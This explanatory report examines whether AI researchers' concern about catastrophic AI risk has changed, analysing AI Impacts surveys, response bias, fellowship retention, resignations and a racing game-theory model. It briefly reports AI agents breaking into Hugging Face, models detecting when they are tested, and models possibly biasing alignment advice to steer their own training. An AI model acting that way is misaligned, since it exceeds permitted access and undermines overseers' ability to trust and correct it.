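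The evidence from 2024 gives some support to their suspicion. OpenAI mentioned safety more often that year than in any other, but it also dissolved its Superalignment team, and a former employee estimated that its AGI safety staff had roughly halved. One year can't establish a pattern, and the company may have talked more about safety because the departures had drawn criticism. Counting OpenAI's safety papers each year would be a poor test, since Strauss and colleagues count only 64 generative AI papers of any kind from the company in more than five years. A better test would compare safety mentions per thousand words with yearly figures for safety staff and computing power, which OpenAI would have to release.

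## Do AI researchers as a group see less risk than before?

AI researchers do not appear to see less risk than before. In the longest series of surveys of them, the median estimate of extinction-level risk was stable from 2016 to 2023 and higher in December 2024. Around that time, Americans' fear of extinction from AI was at its lowest point in YouGov's polls, and many commentators thought the doomers had lost the argument. Nobody seems to have published a large survey of AI researchers conducted since the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, so the effect of that summer on their views is still unknown.

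### Four surveys in eight years

AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites everyone it can reach who recently published at certain leading conferences, and pays people to answer. Almost all the questions have stayed the same, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains, so changes in wording can't account for a trend. But AI Impacts expanded the pool of people it invites, from authors at two conferences in 2016 and 2022 to authors at five conferences and in a journal in 2023 and 2024. Answers about extinction were similar before and after this expansion, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey.

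The latest results, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey | People analysed | Response rate | Median risk of extinction or a similar outcome | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
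|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 5% on two questions, 10% on one | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% on three questions, 10% on one | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% on the general question | 2042 |

*High-level machine intelligence* means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. In every survey, AI Impacts has asked how likely such machines are to have each of five long-run effects on humanity, ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in 2016 were 20% for extremely good and 5% for extremely bad. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median for extremely bad was still 5% in 2022. It was 5% again in 2023.

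AI Impacts later added more direct questions. In 2023, each respondent got one of three versions at random. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version covered only disasters that result from humans' inability to control AI, and the third covered only the next 100 years.

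Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 12 years earlier, but their median risk estimates did not change.

### Why the median doubled

On the general question, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

People who estimate a probability tend to give round numbers. Many say 5% or 10% and few say 7%, so the median usually stays the same for a while and then jumps. If 101 researchers answer a survey, the median is the 51st answer, counting from the lowest. Suppose 52 of them say 5% or less and the other 49 say 10% or more, so that the median is 5%. If two people then move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, although the other 99 have not changed their answers and the mean has risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

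The share of respondents who gave an answer of at least 10% is a better basis for comparing the surveys. For 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a share between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question. For 2024, Portfolio reports 51% across all three versions of the direct question combined. Comparing 51% with 37.8% would exaggerate the rise, because 37.8% is the lowest 2023 result for any single question.

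The published figures are enough to work out roughly what the combined share was in 2023. About half of the respondents got the general version and about a quarter got each of the others. The general version and one of the others had a median of 5%, so at most half of the people who answered them can have said 10% or more. The remaining version had a median of 10%, so at least half of its respondents must have done so. Together with the reported range, this puts the combined share in 2023 between about 41% and 50%:

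$$0.75 \times 37.8\% + 0.25 \times 50\% \approx 41\%, \qquad 0.75 \times 50\% + 0.25 \times 51.4\% \approx 50\%.$$

The share that gave at least 10% therefore rose by between one and ten points, if AI Impacts divided its respondents among the versions in the same way both times. The margin of error on the difference is about three points, so a ten-point rise would be a real change in the answers, but a one-point rise could easily be chance.

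The mean rose by about two points, which could be sampling error. The distribution that Portfolio describes, in which 26% of respondents gave an estimate of at least 25%, suggests a standard deviation of very roughly 23 points. If half of the respondents got the general version, as before, the margin of error on the difference between the two means is also about two points.

The response rate also fell, from 15% to 10%, and the researchers who stopped answering may have been less worried than the rest. Suppose the 2023 survey was right that 45% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and that this share was the same in 2024. The 2024 survey would still have found 51% if these more worried researchers were about 1.3 times as likely to answer as their colleagues. Uneven response could also hide a fall in concern, but it would have to be more uneven. If the true share had dropped to 40%,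 the more worried researchers would have had to be nearly 1.6 times as likely to answer.

Concern among AI researchers as a group has therefore most plausibly stayed stable or grown slightly. The surveys don't track how individual researchers' views change, because AI Impacts draws a new cross-section each time. The people it invited in 2024 had published in 2023, and many may have been new to the field.

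### Support for more safety research

Researchers have also become more likely to say that AI safety deserves a higher priority. In 2016, 47% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted the field to prioritise it more. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) put the share at 68% in a survey of machine-learning researchers. In December 2024, 72% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more or much more safety research. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come before ChatGPT's release, though the 68% figure comes from a different survey.

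Even if the share of researchers who want safety research to have a higher priority stays near 70%, they may want more of it than they used to, because the question is about priority relative to the present. Safety research grew enormously between 2021 and 2024, so a researcher who wanted more of it in 2021 and still wanted more in 2024 had raised her target.

Researchers can support safety research without fearing extinction. Respondents to the separate survey read that AI safety meant making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions", so a researcher who worries only about hospital software misreading X-rays would want more of it.

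Researchers are far less united on whether AI development should slow down. In 2024, AI Impacts asked them which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who chose a *much* slower pace rose from 5% to 9%.

### Does the wording invite high answers?

In January 2024, news outlets reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Critics mainly objected that the survey behind these reports exaggerated the risk, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

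One form of this criticism is that asking for a percentage can inflate estimates of very small risks. Someone who thinks extinction is about as likely as winning a lottery may consider only whole numbers between 0 and 100 and write a small one such as 5. A 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts discusses in its reply, found evidence of such an effect. Some respondents first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

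AI Impacts answers that a person who means one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also finds it hard to believe that the many respondents who gave 10%, 50% or more all meant something tiny. It knows of no one who has repeated the experiment. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't, so reflection doesn't seem to lower the estimates.

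This is a good answer to the claim that 5% is a clumsy way of writing "almost zero". It is less convincing against the possibility that many researchers have no settled estimate and are influenced by the wording of the question. The survey's own results support that possibility. In 2023, the median answer to one of the narrower versions of the extinction question was 10%, while the median for the general version was 5%. Consistent beliefs would not produce a lower figure for the general version, because it includes every disaster that the narrower ones cover. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the gap between the medians was as large as the rise between 2023 and 2024.

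Forecasts of when AI will arrive are even more sensitive to wording. In 2024 the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 there would be high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave the same chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the definition of high-level machine intelligence "a very high bar" because it covers every task and not just most of them, which makes the 2042 date more surprising.

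Other surveys produced lower estimates of the risk. AI Impacts mentions one by Zhang and colleagues (2022), in which respondents to a similar question put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' own survey.

AI Impacts used the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include futures in which people survive but no longer control their fate, and it acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the 5% refers to extinction. Some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind. Headlines about AI wiping out humanity therefore claimed more than the researchers had said.

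These problems make the level of concern uncertain, but they matter much less for the trend. If the format doubles everyone's estimate, it does so in every survey, and a rise or fall will still be visible. Even if the estimates are poor forecasts of disaster, they can be a reasonable indicator of whether researchers have become more or less worried. AI Impacts also accepts that its respondents' forecasts are not very reliable, and defends the survey mainly as evidence against the old assumption that nobody who works on AI fears it.

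### Who answers and who is missing

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part in its survey, and they may think differently from those who did. In the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an example of how much this could matter. If researchers who worry about the risk were three times as likely to answer as those who don't, the true share who give at least a 10% chance of disaster would be about 20%, compared with 40% in the survey.

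AI Impacts considers a bias of that size very unlikely. Its 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people wouldn't have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, which suggests that few left because of the later questions. The strongest evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey because the subject alarmed them. Only 10.3% said that the subject was a particular interest of theirs.

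These arguments come from the survey's organizers, who have ties to the AI safety community. But the check on uninterested respondents is hard to dismiss, and not all the known biases inflate the result. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to answer, and those who did answer gave higher estimates of the risk. The checks all concern 2023, and the lower response rate in 2024 is a reason to repeat them.

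The survey's more important gap may be employees of the companies that build the most capable models. AI Impacts finds respondents through their publications, and these companies publish less than they used to. According to Portfolio, the team that ran the survey thinks these employees are probably under-represented.

It isn't obvious which way this distorts the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such people can also fear AI, since worrying that it will take over requires believing that it will become very powerful.

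Interviews suggest that AI Impacts' risk estimates would be higher if more researchers at frontier developers answered its survey. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this could lead to explosive growth in AI capabilities. Since AI Impacts reaches academics more easily, its survey probably overrepresents the sceptical view. But the sample of 25 is too small to show how large the difference is, and Field and colleagues didn't select it at random.

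Video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research give a more alarming impression. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more. These interviews should carry less weight because, as Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes, Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts, those who agreed to take part mostly had something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

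The missing company staff could also distort the trend. If they are more worried than academics and each new survey reaches fewer of them, this will pull AI Impacts' averages down even when nobody becomes less concerned. In that case, the true rise by 2024 was slightly larger than the published one.

### A larger survey with a calmer result

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, and 54% saw more benefit than risk in AI. Responsible AI UK's figures on researchers' worries appear to come from the same survey.

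AI Impacts argues that its own method is better than the UCL team's. It says that the team had a response rate of 4%, compared with AI Impacts' 15% in 2023, seems to have excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and didn't explain clearly how it chose whom to invite. A rate of 4% leaves much more room for bias, but AI Impacts' own rate had dropped to 10% by the end of that year. The two surveys' results are compatible, so there is no need to choose between them.

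The UCL team asked researchers an open question about their main worry. The answers show what comes to mind, not how likely researchers think a disaster is. If both samples represent the same profession, at least 48% of researchers see a 10% or greater risk of an extinction-like outcome but don't name such an outcome as their main worry.

When AI Impacts asked about particular scenarios over the next 30 years, researchers also worried more about misinformation than about AI with the wrong goals. These are the shares of its 2024 respondents who thought that each scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern, according to Portfolio:

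| Scenario | Share |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools such as engineered viruses; authoritarian rulers control their populations; inequality grows | 69–72% each |
| A powerful AI has badly chosen goals | 46% |

Nearly half of the respondents in this survey thought that powerful AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial concern. But if each had been allowed to name only one worry, this risk might well have come close to the bottom. An open question about people's main worry misses almost everyone who shares this concern.

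The finding that 54% see more benefit than risk is also consistent with AI Impacts' results. In AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey, 68% of participants thought that high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly. Nearly half of these optimists, or about a third of all participants, still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

This hopefulness is the clearest difference between experts and the public. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. A poll on whether AI is good or bad will therefore make experts look unconcerned, even if they give a higher probability of catastrophe than most people.

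The UCL team has published results for only one year, so they can't show a trend.

### Polls from 2026

The publication Cybernews ran the most recent poll of AI researchers, questioning 103 of them online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost four in ten thought developers should slow down work on the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop that work.

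With 103 randomly chosen people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points. If slightly more than half wanted to slow or stop development, the true figure would probably be above 40%, higher than the 34% who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But Cybernews and AI Impacts asked different questions. A researcher might be most optimistic about AI advancing at its present pace and still think that two or three companies should slow down after that summer's incidents. Cybernews also accepted anyone who had contributed to a paper, including preprints, while AI Impacts invites only authors from leading venues.

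Other answers in the Cybernews poll suggest a mix of hope and fear similar to that in the earlier surveys. About 30% of respondents found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Still, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad, including 10% who expected an extremely negative effect. These figures are shares of respondents, so they can't be compared with a median probability.

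In February 2026, before the summer's incidents, a survey of 59 leaders in AI safety found a median risk estimate of 25%. That is two and a half times the median among AI Impacts' respondents, but most people who lead safety organisations chose that work because they think the risk is high. The figure therefore doesn't show what researchers in general think.

Studies of wider groups of experts have a similar limitation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists, a method in which experts typically answer questions, see a summary of the group's views and then reconsider their answers. The group included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers, and many were eligible because they had worked on AI's harms. Differences between their answers and those of conference authors would therefore mostly reflect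 who took part.

Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute may eventually be more useful for following a trend, because the institute surveys experts, experienced forecasters and the public repeatedly and checks which predictions come true. In late spring 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg, in the article that Insider.gr translated, used the institute's polls to support its view that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the chances are still worryingly high. The institute collected its spring forecasts before the Hugging Face incident, so it could measure the summer's effect by asking the same people the same question again.

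Another AI Impacts survey would be the most direct test of whether AI researchers as a group see less risk than before. If AI Impacts took as long to publish as it did last time, the results of a survey conducted in December 2026 would not come out until September 2028.

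## Do individual researchers become less concerned during their careers?

There is no good evidence that AI researchers become less concerned during their careers, but hardly anyone has followed the same researchers for long enough to find out. AI Impacts' surveys suggest that the average level of concern in the profession hasn't fallen. But each survey draws a new sample, so the average could stay the same even if many researchers became less concerned, provided that newcomers were concerned enough to offset them.

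Suppose six members of a research team warned publicly about AI in 2023 and only two still do in 2026. Each of the other four may have become less concerned, left because they were worried, or stayed and stopped talking about their concerns. Outsiders would hear fewer warnings in every case, so they couldn't tell whether any of the four had become less concerned. To find out, someone would have to ask all six in confidence, including any who had left.

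### The same researchers three years apart

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, came close to tracking individual researchers' concern over time. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey. They got 84 replies and could match 49 people's forecasts with the ones they had made three years earlier. The year by which this group saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076.

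These researchers may have come to expect advanced AI later, but the change was not statistically significant in such a small group. Forecasts of when AI will arrive are also a poor measure of concern, since someone can expect it later and still think it just as likely to end badly. Zhang and colleagues asked the panel how good or bad the long-run effects would be, but analysed its answers together with those of newly invited researchers. The published results therefore don't show whether anyone in the panel had become more or less worried. The study also predates ChatGPT by more than two years.

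The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, is better suited to the question because it surveys the same experts repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that this may help separate real changes of mind from noise. A researcher who says 5% in one round and 8% in the next may only be guessing, but a steady rise over six rounds would be hard to dismiss as guesswork.

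LEAP has not run long enough to show how views change over a career. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the eighth round was the first to repeat a question from the first round, about AI's impact on society by 2040. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the ninth round included a question about a catastrophe directly caused by AI.

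### How many people stay in AI safety

Several studies have tracked where people work after training in AI safety, but not what they believe. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* covers the first four rounds of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. In 2024, 78% of the 72 alumni who answered its survey were doing alignment research, and one was working on making AI more capable.

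These 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, which implies a total of about 157. The share of all alumni still working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 85 were, to 90%, if all of them were. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share is probably below the survey's 78%.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, rather than relying on replies. He estimated that about 80% worked in AI safety and another 4.5% worked for frontier developers outside the safety teams. But he found these people through their LinkedIn profiles, so he may have missed fellows who changed fields and no longer list the fellowship. Some of the 647 were also still in a fellowship. Clay had no formal definition of AI safety work and calls his result directional.

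A later survey of MATS alumni, from 2025, is even harder to use. MATS warns that its most engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The results also conflict. The share of alumni at AI safety organisations is 83% to 100% in a table, depending on the intake year, but the summary gives 50% to 80% or more.

Longer records exist for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money and has led many people into AI safety. *More empirical data on value drift* (Todd, 2020) reviewed six samples of its members, counting people as having dropped out if they had stopped both engaging with the movement and doing work that it considers valuable. In one sample of 69 people who attended a retreat in 2014, about ten had dropped out six years later, but only one of the 24 speakers had.

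Todd concluded that people with friends and colleagues in the movement were much more likely to stay. He estimated that within five years about 10% of its most engaged members would leave or become less involved, compared with 40% of people who had pledged to donate but were otherwise hardly involved.

Estimates of retention also depend heavily on the method of counting. In *EA Survey 2018*, Wildeford tried to match respondents across the movement's surveys by email address, and found that only 15% of those from 2015 answered again in 2018. Many of the others had probably changed their address or left it out. He then compared the number of people who took an earlier survey with the number of 2018 respondents who said they had joined by the time of that survey, which suggested that about 60% had stayed. This method can overstate retention, because an early member who first took the survey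 in 2018 can offset someone who left.

| Group | Period | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni who answered in 2024 | Up to about two years | 78% of 72 |
| People from nine AI safety fellowships | Varies | About 80% of 647 |
| Attendees of the 2014 retreat | Six years | About 86% of 69 |
| Members who pledged to donate 10% of their income | Five years | About 74%, extrapolated from yearly losses |
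| Respondents to effective altruism surveys | Four to five years | About 60% |
| Donors whom one member knew personally | Five years | 45% of 38 kept up their level of giving |

The donors in the last row come from *Empirical data on value drift*, an earlier study that Todd included in his review. Most of those interviewed had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic. Their reasons for drifting away varied, but many had started their first job, moved to a new city, married or had children.

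These figures are weak evidence about AI researchers in general, most of whom never joined a movement. They may be out of date even for effective altruists. Todd noted that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal. It has since had one, the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's biggest donors.

A bigger problem is that people can leave AI safety without becoming less worried. One MATS graduate had applied for jobs in the field for years and found it too stressful to live on short-term grants. Another was doing unrelated research at a university but still thought about alignment in their spare time. Someone may also lose their fear of AI but keep a safety job because they enjoy it.

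### Researchers whose views changed

Yoshua Bengio spent years playing down his colleagues' warnings about AI. In an open letter of 8 October 2026, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, he blames motivated reasoning, saying he believed what he had to believe to keep doing the work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution in time. When ChatGPT came out, he realised the field was much further along than he had assumed and decided to devote his life to reducing the danger.

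Bengio's experience suggests one way that a career could make someone less concerned. The longer someone has worked on a line of research, the more painful it is to conclude that the research is dangerous. Even so, the evidence eventually led Bengio to that conclusion.

*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher who has been at OpenAI for almost five years, gives a more technical account. The researcher had expected language models to become an ordinary, limited technology, as earlier kinds of AI had. There were good reasons to expect this, since the models need far more data than humans do, learn only superficially after training, and may get test scores that exaggerate how well they would handle unfamiliar situations. The researcher still accepts all this but no longer thinks it limits the danger much, because models could keep getting better at steering events despite these flaws.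 Models are also getting better at telling when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021 and joined the board of its nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he writes that he "now" sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, which he puts at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. "Now" implies that his view has changed, but he doesn't give an earlier figure for the same period.

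In lectures later that year, which 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip". That figure assumes that people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His 15% estimate takes everything into account, including the chance that they will be more careful, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

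That September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Financial Express (2026). He considers the risk from present models low but worries about superintelligence that could arise once AI improves itself. He says this self-improvement is happening faster than Anthropic had expected. This suggests he expects the danger sooner than before, but not necessarily that he thinks it more likely.

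Public accounts probably make growing concern among researchers look more common than it is, because people who become less worried have less reason to announce it. Someone who thinks disaster is near may feel obliged to warn others, but few would publish a statement saying their concern had eased, and few newspapers would cover it.

Some researchers have nonetheless become less worried about particular parts of the problem. Most of those Garrison Lovely interviewed in late 2025, for instance, expected dangerous AI slightly later than before, which would leave more time to prepare. Bengio is alarmed about the race between companies, but he has become more hopeful about a technical solution and writes that he has "never been more confident" that AI can remain under human control. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that won't scheme, has won more than $200 million from Canada and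 Germany. But his letter also asks researchers to join groups like LawZero, so he has an interest in sounding hopeful about its work.

A more general reason for calm is that AI may help with alignment. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* reports that many researchers consider the hardest part of alignment unsolved but expect better models to solve it. AI has already produced new results in mathematics, so the hope isn't far-fetched. But the OpenAI researcher fears that models may soon bias their advice about alignment, perhaps to influence how developers train later models. The disagreement is largely about whether people can check the models' work. Advice about which experiments to run or how to interpret them is much harder to verify than a mathematical proof, whose validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

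### What resignations can show

Several researchers left AI companies in 2026 with a public warning, but their reasons differed. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in February that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he gave no specific reason for leaving but said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans and the risk that ChatGPT could manipulate its users.

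Jacob Coxon, who was worried about extinction, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he trusted Anthropic's work on safety. He came to the conclusion that neither company was acting responsibly, and in September of the same year he resigned and left the industry.

In October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned over the company's safety culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz describes him as "not even that worried about existential risk".

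These resignations can't show whether the people who stayed have become more or less worried. If five of a company's 1,000 researchers quit in protest, concern among the other 995 could still have risen or fallen. We also can't tell from a resignation when the person became worried. Someone may have had the same fears for years and left only when they found another job or lost hope of changing the company.

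Resignations also show a flaw in the retention studies, which count people who leave the field as lost even if they are still concerned. Financial Express reports that Sharma left to write and study poetry. He would have counted as lost to AI safety in such a study, though he warned when he left that the world was in danger.

The leavers' accounts of their former colleagues are more useful, though second-hand. Coxon told Time, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that many had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw "a decent chance the whole thing just spirals out of control". If he is right, these people are still worried but have stopped believing that they can change the outcome. Coxon also said that many at OpenAI had never really absorbed what was at stake, which would mean that their concern was low from the start and didn't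 decline. But he had spent less than a year at Anthropic, and people who leave in protest may remember their colleagues' doubts better than their confidence.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The largest public statement of concern from people who stayed at frontier AI companies is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support international work on technical tools and rules that would make it possible to control the speed of automated AI research.

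The statement doesn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, by then head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

An early copy of the statement lists 1,171 signatories, and Financial Express counted 1,386 in September. The statement doesn't break them down by company, so their share of the staff is uncertain. Anthropic alone had very roughly 5,000 employees in 2026, so even if every signatory had worked there, they would have been about 28% of its staff. Many work for OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies, so their share of the combined workforce must be lower, and is probably much lower. Their share of researchers alone could be far higher.

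Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, so employees at their companies risked little by signing too, and some may have felt pressure to do so. The statement also came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and nobody had asked the same employees to sign a similar text a year earlier. The number of signatures therefore shows that concern was common and acceptable to voice, but not that it had grown.

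Some signatories' comments do describe a change. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock" even after three years of testing what AI can do. His colleague Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, said that the speed kept surprising her however often she revised her predictions. Both had come to expect faster progress as they gained experience. But only 76 people left comments, and anyone who had become less worried was unlikely to sign.

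### Pressures on speech and belief

Money can discourage worried employees from quitting or speaking out. Employees who own shares in their company lose money if a public warning lowers the share price, and those who haven't earned all their shares lose the rest if they quit. In the unreliable Movchan Agency survey, fear of losing equity was among the most common reasons for silence. Once employees of a newly listed company can sell their shares, more of them may resign and speak out, even if they are no more worried than before.

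Non-disparagement terms, under which someone promises not to criticise a former employer, mainly silence people who have already left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to accept such terms or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the press reported it. Resignations from before and after that date are hard to compare, because some people who left earlier may have had warnings they didn't dare to publish.

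Colleagues influence what people say and probably what they believe. Mowshowitz finds more understanding of the risks among Anthropic's technical staff than at other companies, but he says that much of the company expects to "muddle through" because it is better run than its rivals. A new employee could easily absorb that confidence and become less worried without any new evidence about AI.

Researchers can also find it easier to speak out after their colleagues do. Mowshowitz credits Coxon with setting off the preference cascade of that autumn, and Robinson described himself as "joining a parade" of former colleagues. If each resignation makes the next one easier, several can come close together without a sudden rise in concern. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made it harder for those who remained to speak out, whatever the company's reasons.

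### The argument for staying

Many worried researchers stay because they think they can do more good inside a company than outside it. Christiano joined OpenAI's board for this reason. He doesn't think the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". Developers can strengthen their safeguards, share evidence about risks and slow down when necessary, all without waiting for a law. They would be less likely to do so if only careless people stayed.

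Bengio accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he still asks researchers who put safety first to leave the companies. He argues that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

Whether Christiano or Bengio is right depends on what an individual can change, so the argument for staying is much stronger for some people than for others. A board member who helps oversee safety may be able to delay a dangerous model. A junior engineer who makes a model slightly safer may mostly help the company sell it sooner, and the company could probably replace her within weeks.

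It is also a convenient argument for anyone who likes the job or the salary, and Bengio's history shows how easily intelligent people believe what suits them. An outsider can't tell whether a researcher believes the argument or is using it as an excuse, because the behaviour is the same either way. Researchers could make this easier to judge, including for themselves, by writing down in advance what would make them leave, such as the release of a model that had failed a particular safety test.

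## Why might the public, developers and researchers change at different speeds?

The public, governments, developers and researchers have changed at different times since 2023, and sometimes in opposite directions. In this table, "up" means more concern among the public and researchers, and stronger commitment from governments and developers.

| Level | 2023 | 2024–25 | January–June 2026 | Since July 2026 |
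|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Up | General concern flat; fear of extinction fell, then partly recovered | Hostility up, fear of extinction flat | AI's importance to voters up, general views flat |
| Governments | Up | Down in Washington, up in the EU and New York | | Mixed |
| Developers' rules | Up | Mixed, with weaker promises to stop | Mixed, with weaker promises to stop | Up |
| Developers' actions | Up | Down, mainly at OpenAI | | Up |
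| Researchers | Flat | Flat or slightly up | | More public warnings, but no comparable survey |

A blank cell means there is too little evidence to tell the direction of any change. The growth in public hostility in early 2026 is based on surveys taken about a year apart, so some of it may have happened in 2025.

Six explanations could account for at least part of this pattern, and several may be true at once.

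### Competition

Suppose two AI companies compete for a market worth $100 billion. If they develop AI at the same speed, they split it equally. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets $90 billion and the other $10 billion. Speed also raises the chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, from 10% if both slow down to 30% if one races and 40% if both do. A company that races alone can therefore expect 0.7 × 90 = $63 billion. These are the expected profits in billions of dollars, with company A's first:

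| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 45 and 45 | 7 and 63 |
| A races | 63 and 7 | 30 and 30 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race each other. But A earns more by racing, whatever B does. It earns 63 instead of 45 if B slows down, and 30 instead of 7 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes it, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race too.

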